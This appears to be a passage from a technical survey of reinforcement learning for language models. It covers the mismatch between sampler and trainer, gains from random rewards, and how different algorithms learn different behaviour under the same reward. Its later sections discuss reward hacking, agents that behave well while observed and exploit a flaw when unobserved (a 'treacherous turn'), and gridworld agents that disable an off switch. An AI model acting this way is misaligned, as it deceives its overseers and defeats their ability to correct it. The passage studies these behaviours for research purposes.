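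Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that the mismatch is constant. In their runs, it increased together with gradient noise. The 2026 version reports that the mismatch depends on the current weights and that smaller updates suppress it. It therefore proposes a schedule that lowers the learning rate. These findings may be compatible with Li and colleagues' results, which come from short runs meant to stop before a collapse. The mismatch could stay constant early on and grow once training becomes unstable. Its growth would then be partly a symptom of the instability, even if it also makes the instability worse.

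### What each remedy repairs

Some remedies correct the update after the fact, while others bring the two policies closer together. Only the second kind affects the deployment gap.

| Remedy | Bias in the gradient | Deployment gap | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance weights | Smaller | Unchanged | Bias remains where the cap applies |
| Rejecting outlying answers | Smaller | Unchanged | Loses training data |
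| Score centering | No drift | Unchanged | Less effective with old weights |
| FP16 arithmetic | Smaller | Smaller | Narrower range of numbers |
| Matching batch-invariant kernels | None if weights are current | None if weights are current | Slower generation |

**Truncated weights.** Exact importance weights can be extremely noisy. Li and Liu (2025) treat bias and noise as separate failures: bias pushes training towards the wrong solution, and noise can stall it. Yu and colleagues show why a few tokens dominate the noise. If ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for a token, its weight is

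$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

When *e*^ε is 3, a token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 2.8, while one with probability 0.99 gets 1.02. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, the average of *e*^ε was about 7, but the average of its square was 9.2 million.

Truncated importance sampling caps the importance weight, often at 2, much as V-trace does. Yao and colleagues proposed it for this problem, and their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that it stabilizes training even when the sampler uses very low precision. It did not prevent collapse in a test by Qi and colleagues, which used 1,460 problems that the model already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a reliable algorithm should train it to solve nearly all of them. In one training library, GRPO peaked at 73 percent accuracy without truncated weights and 82 percent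 with them, and both runs then collapsed.

Yu and colleagues' alternative lowers the cap for tokens that the model is confident about, to 1 + 2.3(1 − *p*). They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks and three seeds:

| Treatment | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
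| Exact weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Weights capped at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Rejecting whole answers | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The new cap scored highest on all three models. Its lead over the paper's next-best method, which the table omits, was 0.4 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.7 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about as much as the scores varied between seeds. Where the cap falls matters more than how many tokens it affects. On the first model, a fixed cap of 1.13 affected a similar share of tokens to the new cap, but accuracy fell to 8.9 percent.

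In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed corrections for whole answers, including leaving out answers on which the two programs disagree too much. In Qi and colleagues' test, leaving out these answers kept GRPO stable and reached 95 percent, but learning was slow. Zhong and colleagues found that combining this rejection with truncated token weights closely tracked VeXact in GRPO training. The weights help because multiplying the recomputed ratio by them gives the bypass ratio. In the example above, the weight is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and 1.09 × 1.1 = 1.20.

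The deployment gap seems to have done little harm in that setting, since the two corrections together nearly matched a run without the gap, even though neither correction changes it. Rejection reached 95 percent and FP16 reached 99 percent. Qi and colleagues attribute this difference to the deployment gap, but the noisier updates under rejection could also explain it.

Marek and Ryabinin's **score centering** subtracts the average of *s* under the sampler from each token's gradient, which sets the drift to exactly zero without importance ratios. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B with samplers of decreasing precision. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30 percent training accuracy, truncated weights reached 12 percent, and every other method reached less than 5 percent. Zhong and colleagues saw training collapse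 without such low precision, but in longer runs, which agrees with Marek and Ryabinin's view that a milder mismatch takes longer to do visible damage.

Mismatch caused by outdated model parameters in the sampler needs a different correction. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on answers from a sampler that never received the updated parameters. Accuracy was 12.2 percent with score centering, 20.9 percent with truncated importance weights and 32.0 percent with both, compared with 46.5 percent when the sampler stayed up to date.

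The two papers report different results for PPO, which kept working with old weights in Marek and Ryabinin's runs but failed badly in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the denominator of the ratio. Clipping limits the lag if the denominator uses the sampler's old weights, but the lag never enters the ratio if the denominator uses the trainer's weights from just before each batch.

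Their own method centres the numerical discrepancy, clips the lag and updates the sampler when the importance weights become too uneven. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it reached 51.9 percent accuracy, compared with 57.6 percent when the sampler was always up to date. Without the sampler updates, two of three runs collapsed into answers of about 26 tokens. The KL divergence from normal training stayed low in those runs because the researchers measured it on text from the old sampler, which rarely contained the tokens that training had made more likely.

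Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but coarse steps. FP16's steps are one-eighth as large, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0010 instead of 1.0078. Qi and colleagues found that switching both the sampling and training software to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. A basic policy gradient with importance weights then reached 99 percent on their test problems, and the differences between algorithms almost vanished. Because FP16 has a narrower range, the code must scale the loss to stop small gradients from rounding to zero.

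FP16 helped Qi and colleagues' mixture-of-experts runs too, but in Yu and colleagues' comparison it was barely better than no correction. Yu and colleagues point out that higher precision doesn't guarantee that the sampling and training software will use the same experts. Their uncorrected models also finished above their starting accuracy on average, so there may have been little instability for FP16 to fix.

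**Batch-invariant kernels** add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers in the Feynman test were identical. Thinking Machines then matched the training software to the sampler, which reduced the KL divergence between them to exactly zero. Training ran smoothly with no correction, whereas the unmatched run collapsed without importance weights. In a speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels, up from 26. Matching the kernels removes only the numerical discrepancy, so training still needs a correction when the sampler uses old weights.

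## Can training improve a model when the reward is random?

Suppose a program flips a coin for each answer and gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The reward then contains no information about which answers are right, so if training changes the model systematically, the cause must be the optimizer, the starting model or the data. In some such experiments, models gained more than 20 percentage points on mathematics tests, and researchers disagree about why. Clipping may contribute, but models have also improved without it, and the same coin flips can help one starting model far more than another.

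### Why the average update is zero

When a fair coin flip decides each reward in a GRPO group, every pattern of rewards is as likely as its opposite, and the opposite pattern reverses the sign of every advantage. In a group of two, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −1, while rewards of 0 and 1 give −1 and +1. For any given answers, the updates from opposite patterns cancel, so the average update is zero. The average is also zero with a biased coin, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and every answer has the same chance of a reward.

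Random rewards don't improve a model by strengthening good reasoning, even if the model usually answers correctly. As *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out, most of the rewarded answers will then be right, but so will most of the penalized ones.

The cancellation still holds under several of GRPO's departures from its stated objective. Dividing by the standard deviation or by answer length keeps the average at zero, because an answer's content still has no effect on the sign of its advantage. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the cancellation also holds when the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's. Clipping is the main remaining part of GRPO that could push the model in a consistent direction.

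The cancellation is exact only for the first update on each batch. Later updates start from parameters that the same random rewards have already changed, so the importance ratios are no longer independent of the rewards, although Shao and colleagues' derivation assumes they are. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step using earlier gradients, can also turn gradients that average zero into steps with a nonzero average.

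### Why single runs still move

Individual updates are not zero, so the parameters take a random walk. For fair coins and groups of *G* answers, Mao and colleagues derive the mean and covariance of the update *ĝ*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=0,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F$$

The matrix *F* is the covariance of the gradients of the answers' log probabilities. It depends on the model and the prompts, so both affect the directions the random walk takes. The factor in front is 0.22 for groups of 4 and 0.12 for groups of 8, so smaller groups produce larger random steps.

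A random walk in the parameters can also change average behaviour, even if the parameters don't move on average. Suppose a sigmoid of one parameter gives a model a 0.1 probability of using a helpful method, and an update moves the parameter up or down by 1 with equal probability. The probability becomes either 0.232 or 0.039, which averages 0.136. This drift depends on the curvature of the function that links parameters to behaviour. It can also make a helpful method rarer. If the probability starts at 0.9, the average after the update is 0.864.

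### Large gains in one family of models

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Its accuracy on the 500-problem MATH-500 test started at 49.4 percent and rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 points with random rewards. Giving random rewards with a probability of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001 led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 answers contain any reward, so nearly all groups produce no update. With a probability of 0, the model did not change.

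Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits from pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run it. Those answers were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6 percent. Strengthening the same habit would not help OLMo2-7B-SFT, which wrote code in 98 percent of its answers but got only 21 percent of those right, compared with 40 percent of the rest.

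Telling the Qwen model to start with Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, which supports the idea that code helps. But the increase in code can explain only part of the gain from random rewards. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65 to 95.6 percent would have added about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues mention avoiding repetition as another habit that training can easily strengthen.

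They propose that clipping strengthens such habits. Because its limits are relative, common tokens can gain more probability than rare ones, which would favour whatever the model already tends to write. To test this, they removed the effect of clipping in three ways. One deleted it from the loss, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch had only one update, which leaves nothing to clip. Accuracy rose consistently across random seeds with clipping but showed no meaningful average gain without it, although some runs with clipping deleted from the loss reached high scores by chance.

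The runs with changed batch sizes are weaker evidence because they made only an eighth as many updates. A random walk with an eighth as many steps of the same size covers about a third of the distance, so the model would have changed less in these runs for that reason alone. The runs with clipping deleted from the loss are a fairer comparison. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in 2025, but in a February 2026 revision they present the clipping bias as the explanation and add that gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

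### Memorized problems and poor prompts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether the model improved at all. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it completed none of the problems word for word. Qwen had evidently seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining, so training on random rewards may have made it better at recalling answers.

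Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. In Shao and colleagues' own experiments, most of the gains from uninformative rewards also disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models.

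Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains. Their arithmetic test supports this but does not prove it, because the problems require long, exact calculations, a different skill from competition mathematics. The model may have had no unused habit that random updates could strengthen on such problems.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the base model did much worse when they wrapped each problem in the official chat template, a set of markers and instructions that it had not seen in pretraining. Much of the apparent improvement during training restored accuracy the model already had without the template. Shao and colleagues found that putting a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before each problem raised accuracy from 49.4 to 68.8 percent with no training, nearly as large a gain as random rewards produced.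 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat prompting, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on the same Qwen model. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which have no clipping. Under PPO and GRPO it changed considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and damaged it with another. A random walk would also produce opposite results from different seeds, so this alone does not show a consistent bias. In a simpler test with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start and REINFORCE did not, which is stronger evidence of a bias in GRPO.

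Oertell and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping and normalization. Clipping is the more likely cause. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot bias the first update on a batch, because the advantages still average zero. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), Oertell and colleagues also attribute some of the reported gains to evaluation artefacts.

Chen and colleagues argue that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping was active on about 0.1 percent of tokens and never on more than 0.2 percent. They also proved a bound on how much clipping can change the surrogate. At their settings, the unclipped surrogate is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

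That comparison ignores direction. The unclipped part changes sign at random, so its total effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total effect of a consistent push grows in proportion to that number. A consistent push one-seventeenth as large would therefore match it after about 17² = 289 updates. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps, with several updates in each. The bound limits the effect of clipping on a single update but does not rule out an effect that builds up over a whole run.

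In a more direct challenge, Chen and colleagues followed Shao and colleagues' training settings and ran several trials with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the reverse of the earlier result. However, the two studies used different prompts, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatically checked rewards, calls the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

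### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues found that clipping had a consistent effect on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

They also derived the average change in entropy after a small unclipped update. For a policy with two actions, entropy falls if the more likely action has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is above that. Like the drift in the sigmoid example, this change comes from taking random steps on a curved function, so entropy can rise without clipping even though the average update is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that clipping can reverse the change.

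Accuracy rose in some runs where entropy fell and in others where entropy rose, so lower entropy does not explain the improvement. Concentrating probability on a model's likely answers helps only if those answers are right. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

### Gains in stronger models

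Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping. Its gradients then exploded at around step 150, and its accuracy fell sharply. It also improved with clipping. A larger model, QwQ-32B, improved too, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not.

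These results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen-Math models. They are weaker evidence against contamination as the explanation, because Chen and colleagues report that the distilled model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500 problems. The small Qwen model may also have seen the test, so its failure suggests only that contamination alone is not enough.

Their own explanation starts from how often a coin flip rewards a wrong answer or fails to reward a right one. In a group of *G* answers of which *c* are right, a correct reward would give the right answers a total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

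$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

Chen and colleagues define "damage" as the part of this total that is lost when rewards are random. In a group of 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when 8 are right, 3 when 12 are right and 0.94 when 15 are right. A stronger model also produces fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance. They conclude that stronger models should train more smoothly and benefit more often.

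The formula explains the smoother training better than it explains the gains. Under random rewards, the total advantage of the right answers averages zero, so the average damage equals the whole signal a correct reward would have provided. A strong model loses less without that signal, but that does not explain why it would improve.

### The same answers and the same coin flips

Mao and colleagues tested whether the starting model matters when everything else is equal. They took two versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have released many intermediate versions. One came from the end of pretraining. The other had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more mathematics and other specialized data, a stage called mid-training. Each version wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them.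 They then trained both versions on both sets of answers, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination:

| Source of the answers | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
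| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

For each set of answers, both models received identical text and rewards. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was therefore the same for both, so Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain why one model gained more than the other. Both models also gained more from the answers written by the later version.

The evidence is much stronger for the second set of answers. With the first set, the run that reached 80.0 percent gained 66.5 points, but the other 15 runs of the later model gained only about 0.4 points on average, no more than the earlier model's average of 0.6. With the second set, the average gains are still about 11.7 and 2.3 points when each model's best run is excluded.

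Mao and colleagues argue that random updates can bring out abilities that the later version has but does not yet use reliably. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise links conflicting results to how well a model already fits the task. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain gains on newly generated problems, but the model may have already known the methods, because mid-training included similar arithmetic problems.

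Clipping does not seem necessary either. In an earlier set of 55 runs by the same team, gains occurred even though no token's importance ratio ever left the clipping range.

### Prompts made of random tokens

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but still tested on real arithmetic problems. They used a later version of OLMo-2, which had 50 billion tokens of mid-training and started at 20.5 percent accuracy. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 percent. When the whole prompt was random, training still changed the weights, but every score in 32 runs stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

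Neither kind of prompt contained a problem to solve, and both rewards were uninformative. But the instruction could lead the model to write mathematical reasoning, which the random updates could then strengthen or weaken. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

These runs also included a small penalty that puts the K1 estimate in the loss. With exact sampling and equal answer lengths, the penalty's gradient averages zero. Here the model sampled only from its most likely tokens, which together held 95 percent of the probability, so the penalty could have pushed the model slightly in a consistent direction. Some of the change may have come from the optimizer.

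The best run can be a poor guide to the typical one. The version of OLMo-2 with 5 billion tokens of mid-training gained an average of 26.8 points when trained on its own fresh answers, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

Picking the best run also introduces information about correctness, because someone has to check the answers to know which run is best. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among *N* runs adds at most log₂ *N* bits of this information, or 5 bits for 32 runs. Even one bit is enough to choose a good model over a bad one.

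### Giving credit for a gain

A gain from training with correct rewards does not by itself show that the model learned from them. Training the same model with random rewards shows how much it can improve without information about which answers are correct, and the published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, arithmetic scores rose by an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones, so nearly all of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

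The difference between the gains from correct and random rewards does not measure exactly what the model learned from the correct rewards, because the two runs may improve in different ways. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards at first made the Qwen model write more code, as random rewards did. With correct rewards, its use of code then gradually declined as its reasoning in plain language became more accurate.

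A change under random rewards also doesn't show that the optimizer alone caused it. Mao and colleagues' two models had the same update rule, answers and coin flips, but gained 13.7 and 2.9 points on average. To attribute a change to clipping, researchers need to compare runs with and without it, using equal numbers of updates and enough random seeds to distinguish a consistent effect from random drift. Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both compared several such runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got opposite results.

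## Do different algorithms given the same reward learn different behaviour?

Any systematic change under a random reward must come from something other than the reward. To look for the optimizer's contribution under an ordinary reward, we can keep the reward fixed and change the algorithm. In small environments, standard algorithms with the same reward can learn opposite behaviour, even after they converge. In language models, most methods lead to some reward hacking when the reward is flawed, but they differ in how soon it appears and how far it goes.

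### Four criteria that usually agree

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action does not always take effect, for example because a supervisor overrides it or a damaged motor carries out a different one. The paper covers Q-learning, evolution strategies and Sarsa. Evolution strategies try random variations of the policy's parameters and move towards those that score well. Sarsa resembles Q-learning, but its target uses the value of the next action instead of the highest value in the next state. In this setting, "the next action" can mean the one the policy chooses (Virtual Sarsa) or the one that takes effect (Empirical Sarsa).

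Each algorithm aims at a different criterion:

| Criterion | Algorithms | Response to replaced actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization: the policy has the highest expected return in practice | Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms | Adapts to them fully |
| Bellman optimality: action values are consistent with taking the best action next | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Virtual policy value: action values are consistent with the policy's own next choice | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them |
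| Empirical policy value: action values are consistent with the next action that happens | Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later ones but ignores the current one |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, all four criteria lead to the best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that when something replaces the agent's actions, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if no actions were replaced. The proof assumes a table of action values and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none.

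### One reward and three policies

In their main example, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10 percent of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting earns −3. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and forces the real agent to abort if the simulated one exploits the flaw.

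Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules:

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

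An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8.

The algorithms differ in how they learn from an override. When the supervisor forces the agent to abort, the data contain the action "abort" and a reward of −3. Q-learning lowers its value for aborting, but its value for exploiting stays at 3. It then values reality as if the agent could exploit the flaw there, although the supervisor always blocks that action. Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that followed, which is usually aborting, so it learns to avoid reality. It does not learn that behaving well in simulation would prevent the override. Evolution strategies score whole policies, and the highest-scoring policy completes the task in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

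Langlois and Everitt describe this last policy as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while observed so that it can misbehave later. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

They did not test REINFORCE, but we can work out what it would do. The policy gradient formula assumes that the policy affects an episode only through the agent's actions in it. Here the policy also determines what the supervisor sees. If each state has its own parameters, only episodes that enter the simulation update the simulation's parameters, and exploiting earns more in those episodes. The agent therefore learns to exploit in simulation. The supervisor then blocks it in reality, so it learns to choose simulation, as Empirical Sarsa does.

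An algorithm that ignores replaced actions is not always safer. Langlois and Everitt also compared algorithms in two gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but its later actions are then likely to be random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

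### When selection exposes an incentive

An agent can sometimes earn more reward by changing the situations it will face later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the incentive to cause such changes hidden if the learner does not act on it. They built small "unit tests" to find out which algorithms act on it.

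In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. The designers want an agent that considers only the current reward, so they set γ = 0, and an agent passes the test by defecting. An agent that always cooperates would earn more over time, averaging 0 per step compared with −0.5 for one that always defects.

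REINFORCE almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, agents often failed the test by cooperating, although the rewards and discount factor had not changed.

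REINFORCE with γ = 0 compares actions by their immediate reward, and defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the learner did last time. Population-based training compares learners whose past actions have put them in different situations. A learner that has been cooperating scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so it copies the cooperator. The stated objective is still the immediate reward, but selection favours learners whose earlier actions made that reward higher.

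This can happen even when the interval is a single step. Suppose one of five cooperators starts to defect. It earns 0.5 once, and selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. Each defector's reward then falls to −0.5 after its first defection, while the remaining cooperators still earn 0, so selection replaces the defectors with cooperators.

Krueger and colleagues tested these explanations with two other algorithms. They first replaced population-based selection with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized the total reward over an interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tested Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, and the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. A Q-learning agent usually repeats its previous action, so its estimate for defecting comes largely from repeated defections, which earn −0.5. The agent failed to defect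 only when it started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that memory, it always learned to defect.

One remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was small populations with one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

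The results were similar in a supervised test, where a deliberately wrong prediction made a later target easier to predict. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more, and context swapping did not help. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it shows how selection can amplify this effect but not how large the effect is on real platforms.

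### Why better optimization can make a flawed reward worse

Reward hacking is different because the reward itself is probably the main cause. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if some change of policy increases that reward's expected value while lowering the expected true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes a result from the same work by Skalse and colleagues, that a nontrivial reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

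If the policy with the highest expected reward is a hack, every optimizer that reaches the maximum will learn to hack. A weaker optimizer may do less harm only because it stops earlier. But if a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward, the reward does not determine which one the model learns.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the second case. A program gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and to some wrong ones, which count as hacks. Let *p* be the probability that it accepts an answer, and *q* the share of hacks among accepted answers. If training follows the exact gradient of *p* in very small steps, the log-odds *z* = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) changes at the rate

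$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)\left(u\cdot v+q\,|u|^2\right),\qquad u=\bar s_H-\bar s_G,\quad v=\bar s_G-\bar s_N$$

Each *s̄* is the gradient of the log probability of a group of answers: correct (*G*), hacks (*H*) or rejected (*N*). The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with the share of hacks.

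Suppose there are three possible answers, each with its own parameter in a softmax, the function that turns parameters into probabilities. The correct answer starts with a probability of 0.1, the hack with 0.2 and a rejected answer with 0.7. The two terms in the brackets are then −1 and 2*q*, so the share of hacks grows if it is above one half, which it is at the start, when it is two thirds.

The natural gradient, another exact method, gives a different result. It measures steps by how much they change the policy. It increases the parameters of both accepted answers equally, so the hack stays twice as likely as the correct answer.

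| Probability of acceptance | Correct answer, ordinary gradient | Correct answer, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 15% | 30% |
| 99% | 7% | 33% |

Both methods raise the expected reward at every step and approach its maximum. With the ordinary gradient, the probability of the correct answer eventually falls towards zero. If the correct answer and the hack swapped starting probabilities, the hack's probability would fall towards zero instead. The flawed reward function rewards the hack, but the optimizer and the starting model determine how strongly the model learns to favour it.

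No optimizer can reliably solve this problem with the reward alone. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because the record would look the same if the hacks and the correct answers swapped roles. The result also covers penalties for moving away from a reference model.

### Choosing the best of many answers

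In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. The model's weights do not change, so any reward hacking that results cannot come from clipping, bootstrapping or other features of the training update.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared this method with PPO. Human judgements are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized the proxy score and measured what happened to the gold score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

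$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy model. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did for the same change in the gold score. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence from the initial model of only about 5.9. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher gold score before that score began to fall. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping it early.

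The gold score fell under two very different methods, so the proxy reward is the likely cause. The score peaked higher under PPO, so the method also affected how much real improvement came before the decline.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives examples of answers that PPO can produce as the true score falls. One answer strung together aerospace terms with little meaning. Another discussed Caribbean travel at length but left out the requested price comparison with Las Vegas.

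Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on real improvement that applies to any way of choosing answers from preference data. It assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\,aM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL divergence from the original model, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *a* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. If *aM* is 1,000, doubling the limit requires *aM* to grow to about 8 trillion. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a scaling law of this form fitted both best-of-*n* and a method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers.

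### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, using a reference model for comparison.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. With all three methods, the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, was less prone to the decline. The largest IPO model, with 6.9 billion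 parameters, showed little or none.

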